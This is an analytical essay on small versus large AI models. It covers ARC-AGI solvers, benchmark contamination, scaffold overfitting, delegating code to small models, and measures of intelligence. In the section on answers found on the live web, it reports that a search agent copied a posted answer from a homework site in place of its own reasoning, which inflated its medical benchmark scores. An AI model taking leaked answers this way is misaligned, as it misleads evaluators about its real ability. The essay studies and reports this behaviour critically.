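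Vakde got a similar score without the special designs. He trained a small transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Training the model and generating its answers cost 67 cents in total. An earlier version with 28 million parameters scored 27.5%, and he wrote in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* that this beat every language model that did not reason before answering. The newer version has twice as many layers and outscored many language models, but Vakde now compares it only with systems that train on the puzzles in a similar way.

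The comparisons with language models are out of date. Vakde writes that language models have now saturated both benchmarks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that a system built on large models scored 72.9% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in February 2026, at $38.99 per puzzle. TRM's direct successors have improved much less. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

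Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest. A year earlier, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. The small model scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B at low reasoning effort (22.8%) but lower than Qwen3.8-27B at a high setting (42.4%).

### Which parts of HRM mattered

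Sapient credited HRM's score to its brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module guides a fast one. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested this by changing one part at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, scored within about five points of HRM, so the design contributed little.

The outer loop, in which HRM feeds its predicted grid back into itself and revises it, contributed much more. One revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when it answered in a single pass.

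Making variants of the examples was also essential, though HRM needed far fewer than the 1,000 per puzzle that Sapient used. With 300 it scored almost as well, and with 30 it came within 4% of its best result. Variants mattered more in training than in the final vote. The vote may matter more for TRM, since *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting over 1,000 predictions added 10.75 points.

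Sapient trained HRM on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 it was later tested on. When ARC Prize trained it on only those 400 puzzles' examples, its score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of what HRM learned came from the test puzzles' own examples. HRM never saw the answers to the test grids, so Kellogg's summary that it "mostly just memorized answers" is wrong. It learned each puzzle's rule from the examples that every solver receives.

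A fairer objection is that HRM, TRM and Vakde's model all train on hundreds of test puzzles together, while a person sees them one at a time. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about 21% if it trained on each puzzle separately. Vakde accepts this objection. When he trained his own model on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%, so more than half of its original score depended on learning from many puzzles at once.

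The ablation also showed that HRM receives only the test grid and a label for the puzzle when it answers, without the worked examples. It learns which rule goes with which label during training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle, even an easy one, without more training. TRM has the same limit, and scored zero when researchers replaced its labels with blank or random ones. More training can partly solve the problem. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), a TRM that scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles reached 6.67% on hidden ones after further training within the contest's time limit.

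### From 24% to 91% in the Kaggle contest

ARC Prize holds its annual contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Each entry has 12 hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles on four modest graphics processors, with no internet access. These rules exclude commercial models that run on their developers' servers.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private half of the puzzles. Two NVIDIA researchers built it from a 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3. They trained it on 3.26 million puzzle variants, many of them machine-made, and added test-time training for each hidden puzzle. NVIDIA says it outperformed far larger and more expensive models. Opus 4.5 did better, but cost $2.20 per puzzle, compared with $0.20 for NVARC.

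In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles. Faisal adds that it is open source, and attributes the year's overall progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Neither article describes the system's parts or size, so the score is not yet evidence for tiny models.

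Another entry shows that the hardware can run quite large models. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, got their best score, 56.67%, with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters. They removed some of its experts, the interchangeable parts of a mixture-of-experts model, to save memory, and let the model check its answers with programs.

Their other results suggest that training for the puzzles helped less than one might expect. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles and better use of the four processors raised the NVARC model's average score from 28.96% to 33.06%, but adding up to 95,993 machine-made puzzles didn't improve it further. They raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how the model ran, such as by limiting its reasoning and checking each answer with a short program. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the same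 model without their training or the time limit, so much of their work went into getting a general model to finish in time.

Vakde suspects that developers train their language models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. He suspects this because models without the later stages of training still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. If he is right, the scores of large models, possibly including Qwen's, also come partly from specialised training.

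Parameter count is a poor guide to ability on these puzzles. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which has no neural network, searches for a short program that reproduces the worked examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time on each. This is more than TRM solved, and close to the 12.64% that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists for the third-placed contest entry, although that entry was tested on hidden puzzles.

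### Training for a kind of work

In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model with about 20 billion parameters, for the broader job of finding documents. Given a question, their system returns up to 30 documents for another model to use in its answer. The software around the model stores the documents, keeps a list of candidates and records which claims the model has checked. The model decides what to search for, what to keep and when to stop. It learned first from 899 recorded searches by GPT-5.4, then by trial and error on questions about company filings.

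The table shows average recall, the share of relevant documents that ended up in the final selection. Training covered four of the eight kinds of search.

| Model | All eight tests | Four kinds in training | Four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness-1 | 73.0% | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 76.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 61.6% | 54.7% | 68.6% |
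| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2% | 20.2% | 32.2% |

The skill clearly carried over to kinds of search outside the training. But Harness-1 led GPT-5.4 by six points on the kinds it was trained on and trailed it by about two points on the others, so the training did give it some advantage on the familiar kinds.

Jiang and colleagues report the opposite pattern. Harness-1 beat Context-1, another search model of the same size, by 17.0 points on the unfamiliar tests and 7.9 on the familiar ones. But Tongyi DeepResearch also did much better than Context-1 on two of the unfamiliar tests. Compared with the best open rival on each test, Harness-1's average gain is about 8 points on the familiar tests and 4 on the unfamiliar ones.

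The comparison with GPT-5.4 is also uneven, because GPT-5.4 ran in Context-1's scaffold rather than Harness-1's. Jiang and colleagues found that moving the same model to their own scaffold adds about 4 points of recall. This gain is larger than Harness-1's overall lead of about 2 points, so GPT-5.4 might well have scored higher than Harness-1 in the same scaffold.

Training contributed more than the scaffold to the improvement over GPT-OSS-20B. On BrowseComp+, a test of difficult searches, the untrained model had a recall of 11% and the trained model 58%. With all the scaffold's special functions switched off, the trained model still reached 51%.

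### Outside the test

HRM, TRM and Vakde's transformer take in coloured grids and produce coloured grids, so they cannot answer a question in words or write a program. HRM's design also did well on hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but only after separate training for each. Case and Danger similarly built a version of AlexNot that recovers equations from noisy measurements. In both cases the method could be applied to new problems, but the finished puzzle-solver could not. Harness-1 can search kinds of documents it never trained on, but it relies on another model to write the answer.

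*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model that solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in under a second of processor time each. Pathway acknowledges in *Introducing BDH-CQ* that the model is specialised for this kind of visual reasoning, while the commercial models it competes with are general-purpose systems.

*When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) uses chess and LoRA to argue for specialised AI. Chess is a good example of a skill that can be valuable without being general, since people don't expect a strong chess program to do other tasks. LoRA also makes specialisation reversible, because removing the added parameters restores the original model and any general abilities it had.

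The tiny models' scores are still an achievement in data efficiency. Vakde's model learned from about a thousand puzzles, while a language model trains on a large part of the web. His 67 cents covers all of his model's training, whereas a language model's price per puzzle leaves out most of its training cost. François Chollet designed the puzzles to test the ability to work out a new rule from a handful of examples. According to Vakde's summary, Chollet considers this ability necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence.

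Some of the efficiency comes from knowledge the designers built in. They train the model on rotated and recoloured examples because these changes usually leave a rule intact. Vakde dislikes this shortcut and wants to remove it. He also gave his model a way to represent each cell's position in three dimensions, and its score fell from 44% to 24% without it. A person facing an unfamiliar kind of problem would have to discover such things alone.

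A correct grid can be weak evidence that a model has fully understood the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) asked models to use each rule in five other ways, including defining it, editing a grid and working backwards. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid for 87.6% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but passed all five other tests on only 37.6%.

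## Tests for leaked answers, and results on private and everyday work

A small model with search, extra training or a scaffold can gain many points on a public test and then do no better on a user's own problems. The test's answers may be in the datastore or on the web, while the answers to the user's problems are not. The model's developers may have trained it on the kind of question the test asks. The scaffold's developers may have tuned it using its score on the test. Researchers have looked for all of these, usually by removing the suspected help and measuring how far the score falls.

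### Shared text in the datastore

RETRO, a 2021 model that fetched similar passages as it predicted text, had a datastore so large that it almost certainly contained some of the test text. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore grouped the test chunks by the longest run of tokens that each shared with the retrieved text. Retrieval helped less when the overlap was small, but it still helped on chunks that shared at most eight tokens in a row, so the team concluded that RETRO did more than copy.

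Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, looked at single tokens instead of whole chunks. They rebuilt RETRO with 425 million parameters and 52 billion tokens of text. Retrieval cut the average prediction error by 11% overall, 42% on code and only 3% on Wikipedia. For every test token, they checked whether it and the tokens just before it also appeared in a retrieved passage. Where five tokens in a row matched, the error was 6% of the error on tokens with no match. On tokens with no match, retrieval made the predictions slightly worse on balance, so nearly all the gain came from text the model could copy.

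That is strong evidence against the claim that RETRO did more than copy, combining retrieved text with what it learned in training, although the rebuilt model was small and used about 2.5% as much data as the original. It is weaker evidence against using retrieval in place of stored facts, because looking up a name also involves copying it. If a passage names Florence as Dante's birthplace, a correct "Florence" counts as overlap whether the passage duplicates the test page or comes from an independent source.

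Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured the effect of leaked answers by planting them in the documents a model searches. They ran 135 of HotpotQA's two-document questions in three conditions: with the normal documents, with an added sentence stating the correct answer, and with that sentence changed to state a wrong answer of similar type and length. All three models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct sentence than with the wrong one. This difference combines the help from a right answer with the harm from a wrong one.

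The experiment also compared model sizes. With the normal documents, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters led the 14-billion version by 5.0 points. With the answer planted, the larger model trailed by 0.6 points, which is a statistical tie. A leak can therefore make a small model look as good as a larger one even if both have the same documents. The experiment cannot show how often leaks occur in practice, and its question selection favoured short answers, which are easy to copy.

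### Answers on the live web

A system that searches the web can find the test itself. Researchers post benchmark questions and answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, and other people copy them elsewhere. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from the company Perplexity. They counted a question as leaked if the agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 hard questions written by experts. It happened on about 1% of questions in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

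Leaked questions might be easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the whole HLE score (0.034 × 15). Search roughly tripled the HLE score of Perplexity's most thorough agent, so the leaked copies explain very little of the gain.

Other copies of the test questions may explain more of the gain from search. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, the same agent's HLE score dropped noticeably, although it stayed well above its score without search. Newer pages evidently helped, and some of them probably discussed or repeated the test questions. The date filter was imperfect because it relied on dates that many pages lack.

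Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a finer definition of a leak in their audit, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They separated cases in which an agent only received a suspicious link, opened a page with the question's wording, or opened a page with both the question and its answer. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter search model, on six sets of medical questions. The last column of the table shows the share of questions for which the agent opened a page with the answer, calculated from their counts.

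| Questions | Without search | With search | Gain (points) | Answer page opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| HLE, medical subset | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |

The last column also gives an upper limit on the points that detected leaks could have added, since a leak can at most turn a wrong answer into a right one. On the first four sets, leaks could account for the whole gain. They probably do not on MedMCQA, because the agent still scored about 85% on the questions where it opened no answer page. On the two hardest sets, leaks could account for only a small part of the gain.

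Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, on the HLE subset. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score and its score on questions with no suspicious link, which measures inflation only if questions with and without such links are equally hard. The agent opened an answer page for only three of the 149 questions, so leaks could have added at most two points. The limit may be a little higher, since the detector missed about a sixth of the leaks that human checkers found on Medbullets.

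How often an agent finds leaked answers is also a poor measure of how much its score depends on them. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and so had little to gain; with search it scored 99%. A weak model could gain far more from the same pages, so leaks are a particular concern when a small model with search is compared with a large one.

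### When finding the answer is the point

Supporters of retrieval can reply that search exists to find answers somebody has already written down. Han and colleagues partly agree, arguing that people use search agents mainly for current information and research reports. They recommend testing those uses instead of general knowledge or reasoning.

A user who wants a fact, such as a pharmacist checking a dose, needs the correct answer from a reliable source and does not care whether the model could have worked it out. Some apparent leaks are ordinary research. Valyu's agent, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA. PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed articles, and the benchmark normally supplies text from the article's abstract anyway.

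The reply fails when readers take the score as a measure of reasoning. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Tongyi DeepResearch was working through a medical case when it found the answer on Chegg, a homework site. It dropped its own reasoning and adopted the posted answer. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time when it opened an answer page and 79% of the time one turn later. A doctor with a new patient will not find a page that describes the case and marks the correct option, so that gain would not carry over to clinical practice.

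The gain on MedXpertQA is more relevant to that doctor. The agent found almost no posted answers there and still improved by 12 points, presumably by reading pages about the diseases and drugs in the questions. Similar pages would exist for many new cases.

### Training on the test's questions

On tests designed for search, a model may already remember the answers from training. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, but according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, nine models answered between 11% and 44.5% of its questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* instead asks about facts from the previous 90 days. All nine models scored below 2% on these questions without search, and with search they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp.

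The Decoder attributes the drop to models no longer being able to answer from memory, not to harder questions. The closed-book results support this, but recent facts may also be harder to find because they appear on fewer pages. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) used a single search service and acknowledges that the service's coverage could affect the scores. If memory is the main cause, the older test inflates the scores of models that remember a lot, which are often the larger ones. It would therefore understate how well a small model with search does against them.

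To test whether models had memorised questions from GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems, researchers wrote over a thousand new problems to match it in style and difficulty. Some model families did clearly worse on this new set, GSM1k (2024), although the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Han and colleagues cite the result as evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of many model families.

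A model can also be trained on the kind of question in a test without seeing the test itself. In a 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task. They do not consider it cheating, since it can teach a real skill, but it makes comparisons unfair when one model has had more of it than another. To correct for this, they trained every model on the same relevant examples before testing it, and much of the apparent advantage of newer model families disappeared.

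Training may carry over poorly even to similar tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites IFBench, a 2025 test of whether models follow exact instructions, such as a required word count. Models trained on a small set of such instructions did well on those instructions but poorly on new ones. The search model Harness-1 showed a milder version of this. It beat GPT-5.4 only on the kinds of search it had trained on.

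Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy would also help to judge the tiny puzzle-solving models, which trained on the examples in the test puzzles. To compare these models fairly with larger ones, researchers would have to give the larger models the same training. That would be expensive, and outsiders can't train a model this way if its developer keeps its parameters private.

### Scaffolds chosen by their scores

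Scaffold authors usually try many versions and keep the best. This raises the reported score even if no version is really better than the others. Suppose that 20 versions of a scaffold each have a 50% chance of solving any task. On a test of 100 tasks, chance alone gives each version's score a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

The best of 20 such scores will average about 59%, but the version with the best score will average 50% again on 100 new tasks. Authors also read the failures and add rules to fix them, but a rule that fixes one task may be useless or harmful on another.

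Software can now run this search automatically. An optimiser, often itself a language model, rewrites the scaffold, tests it, and keeps the changes that raise the score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested whether the gains carry over to new tasks, using a version of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. The optimiser worked on 45 tasks, ten others were used to choose which version to keep, and 34 more were held out for the final test. On the held-out tasks, the chosen scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, made no difference for GPT-5.4, and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 1.4 points. The average gain was about zero, although the same method had raised scores on the tasks used for optimisation. A test with only 34 tasks could have missed a real gain of a few points.

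Other results are more favourable. *AutoSaddler* (2026) improved a scaffold for GAIA2, a test of general assistants, and measured it on separate tasks. The success rate rose by 5.9 points to 57.4%, even when the optimiser had worked in a different simulated world from the test's. The scaffold also added 5.6 points for another model, which would be unlikely if the optimiser had only exploited one model's quirks. On Terminal-Bench 2, it scored 2.5 points higher than a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand.

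*EMHO* (2026) optimises scaffolds for agents that move around and handle objects. The final scaffolds beat the original on held-out tasks, but in several runs the later rounds kept raising the score on the practice tasks while the held-out score levelled off or fell. Stopping earlier would have given a better scaffold. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tries to prevent this by drawing practice tasks from five benchmarks at once, so that a change has to work for all of them. It then tests on five other benchmarks.

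Scaffold gains can therefore be real, but a score on the tasks used for tuning is poor evidence of how large the gains are. This applies to the GVS5H loop, which Gao and colleagues revised after earlier tests. Bennett's rerun used problems from the same set, so it does not show how well the loop would do on other problems.

### Handing coding work to a small model

Private work avoids the problem of answers posted online, and it can include time and effort that benchmarks leave out. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) describes about three months of trying to get useful programming out of small open models. Jain is an independent researcher developing self-hosted AI infrastructure with potential commercial uses, so he had some reason to hope small models would do well.

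In his main experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 read the code and either wrote the change itself or described it for a small local model to write. When the small model wrote the code, Opus 5.5 reviewed it before applying or rejecting it. The small models, Qwen3-Coder and Nemotron Cascade 2, each have about 30 billion parameters and use about 3 billion per token. He evaluated the finished program with hidden tests. The costs below cover only Opus 5.5, at list prices, and the cost per session in the first suite is calculated from the other columns.

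| Method | Passed | Opus cost per session | Opus cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite: Opus alone | 15 of 15 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| First suite: one task for Qwen | 12 of 15 | $0.17 | $0.21 |
| First suite: task split for Qwen where possible | 14 of 15 | $0.19 | $0.20 |
| Second suite: Opus alone | 45 of 45 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Second suite: Nemotron | 12 of 45 | $0.35 | $1.31 |
| Second suite: Qwen | 0 of 45 | $0.36 | – |

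The small models did contribute useful code. In the first suite, Qwen's code was kept in all 26 successful delegated sessions. But delegation saved no money, partly because of failures and partly because Opus still had to read the program, explain the task and check the result, while the change itself cost little to write. Even if every delegated session in the second suite had succeeded, each success would have cost more than twice as much as letting Opus do the work. The true gap is larger, because Jain did not count the cost of running the small models.

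The very low scores in the second suite are partly due to a scaffold rule that rejected any code that renamed a function's input, even by removing a leading underscore. Jain later tested 36 pieces of code rejected only for that reason, and 19 passed the hidden tests. Without the rule, Qwen might have succeeded up to 12 times instead of never.

The samples are small, with five kinds of task in the first suite and 15 tasks in the second, each repeated three times per method. An AI system helped write the tasks and tests, and Jain keeps the records private, so nobody else can check them. He also replaced 16 sessions of the second suite that a subscription limit had kept from starting. Counting those as failures would give 37 of 45 for Opus alone and 8 of 45 with Nemotron.

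A small model may be better suited to finding the relevant code than to changing it. Jain cites *Scrouting* (2026), in which a small model explores the code and larger models then write the fix. This setup solved 159 of 266 tasks, compared with 158 for the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solved task. Some of the saving could come from choosing among the larger models, however.

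Everyday use also reveals faults that a benchmark score may not show. Jain logged 2,816 timed exchanges between his coding tools and various open models, and 157 (5.6%) ended in an error such as an empty reply or a broken connection. If errors occurred at random at that rate, a task with 20 exchanges would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one error.

### Private codebases and office tasks

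Public programming tests usually draw on open-source projects, whose code and fixes may be in a model's training data. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, compared models' results on public and private projects in the original SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, which put it ahead of GPT-5. Leaked solutions could explain part of the drop, but the private projects may just be harder. Repairs made for SWE-Bench Pro V2 later showed that the grading of the public tasks was also unreliable.

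Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses only private code, which the company licensed from other businesses. One task is to fix a billing system in which each business handles tax differently and some customers are exempt. The instructions are brief, but the model can find the details it needs in the code and connected services. Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and scaffold eight times on each of ten tasks, for 640 runs in total.

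Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8%, GPT-6 Astra solved 33.8%, and the open model GLM 5.3 solved 28.8%. GLM had solved about 96% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a near-perfect public score can reveal little about how a model will do on difficult private work. It is unclear from these scores whether GLM did worse because the private tasks were harder or because the public ones were familiar. Fable and GLM both ran in Claude Code, so their scores can be compared directly. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and the ten-point gap between the two models equals the weight of one task, so it could easily change. Specific Labs licenses private code for its benchmarks, which gives it an interest in concluding that such code makes a better test.

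The difficulty extends beyond programming. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of general capability. If the strongest models fall short on such work, a small model is not ready for it just because it matches their benchmark scores.

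### Small models with one job

Small models succeed most clearly where a business needs the same narrow task done many times. Airbnb's engineers trained a model with 2 billion effective parameters to detect content that breaks the company's rules on pricing and payment. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) reports that the model matched leading commercial models on 10,000 held-out examples, answered in under a tenth of a second, and cost about a hundredth as much. Airbnb built both the model and the test, and only the small model had trained on Airbnb's examples. The comparison is therefore uneven, but the training is not a flaw here because the test closely resembles the work the model will do.

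Backbase, a company that sells banking software, has reported a similar result with real customers. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents and declines when the documents do not support an answer. The paper puts the model's cost at between a twentieth and a fiftieth of GPT-4.1's. According to *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026), the model's query resolution rate was 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's in a seven-month test with 3,297 interactions at a large US financial institution.

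Questions from live customers are a better test than a public question set, since nobody can post them in advance. But Backbase developed the model and ran the study itself. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and was far behind the leading models by the time the results came out. A query can also be resolved without being answered correctly.

Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, relied on instructions instead of training. He adapted the prompt to each model's typical mistakes on a banking benchmark, then measured success on held-out tasks, which guards against prompts that suit only the practice tasks. In one of the three budget settings, the system passed difficult situations to a larger model, so success there does not show that the small model could manage alone.

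The 7% in the title covers the cost of running the models and excludes developer time. The method also needs a reliable way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides this, but a bank may have to build it. These costs could outweigh the saving for a small operation.

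## What a score can show about intelligence

A business can use a small model that does one job well without asking whether it is intelligent. The claim that parameter count matters little to intelligence is harder to judge, because it depends on what intelligence is and whether benchmarks measure it.

### Skill that knowledge or practice can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguished skill at a task from intelligence. He argued that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a known task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the program unlimited practice. Neither method necessarily makes the program better at anything else.

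Chess is his main example. In the 1970s many researchers thought a program would need planning, reasoning and learning to beat a champion, because people use these abilities when they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were no use outside similar board games. A person's skill at chess is evidence that they can learn other things, because they had to learn the game, but a program's skill may only be evidence that its designers found a shortcut.

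Other definitions put more weight on achievement. Legg and Hutter summarised about 70 of them in 2007 as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that standard, a datastore that helps a small model achieve more goals makes the system more intelligent. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

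skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Three of these terms refer to the shortest program that would do the task well enough:

- **Priors:** the share of that program that the system already contains at the start.
- **Experience:** the share that new and relevant information supplies during practice.
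- **Generalisation difficulty:** the share still missing when one has both the starting system and the simplest program that handles every practice case.

No computer can in general calculate the length of the shortest program, so the formula is more useful for reasoning about systems than for scoring them.

On Chollet's definition, neither looking up a fact nor remembering it is evidence of intelligence, although finding and understanding the right passage might be. The shortest program that answers a question about a university's founding year is little more than the year itself. If the datastore counts as part of the system, the system contains the whole answer at the start, so generalisation difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing to the measure of intelligence. Counting the retrieved passage as experience gives the same result. The same is true of a large model that memorised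 the year in training, because it also had the whole answer at the start.

The size of the datastore hardly matters either, because the formula counts only information relevant to the task. A trillion-token datastore with one relevant sentence counts for little more than that sentence alone.

Chollet also discusses a case close to a hand-written scaffold. An engineer studies one kind of question from an IQ test, works out a method and writes it down as a program. The program answers correctly, but Chollet credits the intelligence to the engineer. Some invented numbers show how his formula handles this. Suppose a model alone reaches a skill of 0.6 on a task, with priors of 0.2, experience of 0.3 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The task contributes

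0.6 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.72.

An engineer then adds a scaffold that contains much of the solution. Skill rises to 0.9, but priors rise to 0.6, while experience falls to 0.2 and generalisation difficulty to 0.3:

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.2) ≈ 0.34.

The system is half as skilled again, and its measured intelligence has fallen by more than half.

How much a scaffold lowers the result depends on what it contains. The GVS5H loop's instructions contain almost no information about any particular problem, while the trade-records scaffold that made every decision itself contained nearly the whole solution. The formula also ignores computation, though Chollet suggests that others could add it. The GVS5H loop's extra text therefore does not lower its result, so anyone who objects to the extra computation needs a different measure.

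Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but treats such efficiency as a sign of it. The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because their training on much of the web counts towards their priors, and outsiders rarely know how much of a test's solution that training contained. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to limit this advantage.

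### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have no perfect measure to check a test against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to support the claim that a test measures such a quality. Researchers now use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure.

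Some uses of a test don't require evidence that it measures intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer may not care whether a worker can arrange blocks, as long as a block test predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, a bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions mainly needs a test that predicts how well the model will answer them. But anyone who interprets the bank's result as evidence of intelligence has to show that the test measures intelligence.

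They work out what else the score should and should not correlate with. In one of their examples, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The same correlation would appear if the test measured academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate with peers' ratings of the students' tenseness but not with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

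A test can still be a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor one if only the scores rise. Tuning a scaffold or training a model for a benchmark is a kind of coaching, so a gain on the benchmark should be checked against performance on other work. The search model Harness-1 partly passed this check, since it also improved on kinds of search it had not trained on.

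Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and scores on a creativity test correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in scores does not reflect creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with a laboratory measure of creativity, the share that does reflect creativity is probably between 36% and 84%. Researchers could use the same method to check whether a "reasoning" benchmark partly measures stored facts. Few researchers use this method even in psychology, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

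There is also little evidence that language-model benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of this construct validity, though even a designer's suggestion that a test better captured users' intentions could count. Only 16% used statistical tests or error estimates to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat subjective, and they agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

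The AIME is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle large numbers.

Low scores can also mislead. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which is itself difficult for some models, and complicated instructions can reduce weaker models' performance the most. A scaffold that corrects the format would raise such a model's score without improving its reasoning. That gain would not necessarily be inflation, because the new score would depend less on formatting and might measure reasoning better.

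### Looking for a general ability

If models differ in some general ability, those that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a way to look for this pattern. It takes many models' scores on many tests and separates the variation the tests share from the variation specific to each test, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains. Chollet compares the shared part to physical fitness, which would show up as a correlation between people's performance in running, swimming and sit-ups.

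Several studies have found a strong common factor across benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Each benchmark's correlation with that factor was above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% (0.76²) of the variation in its scores. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found that a common factor accounted for 66% of the variation overall.

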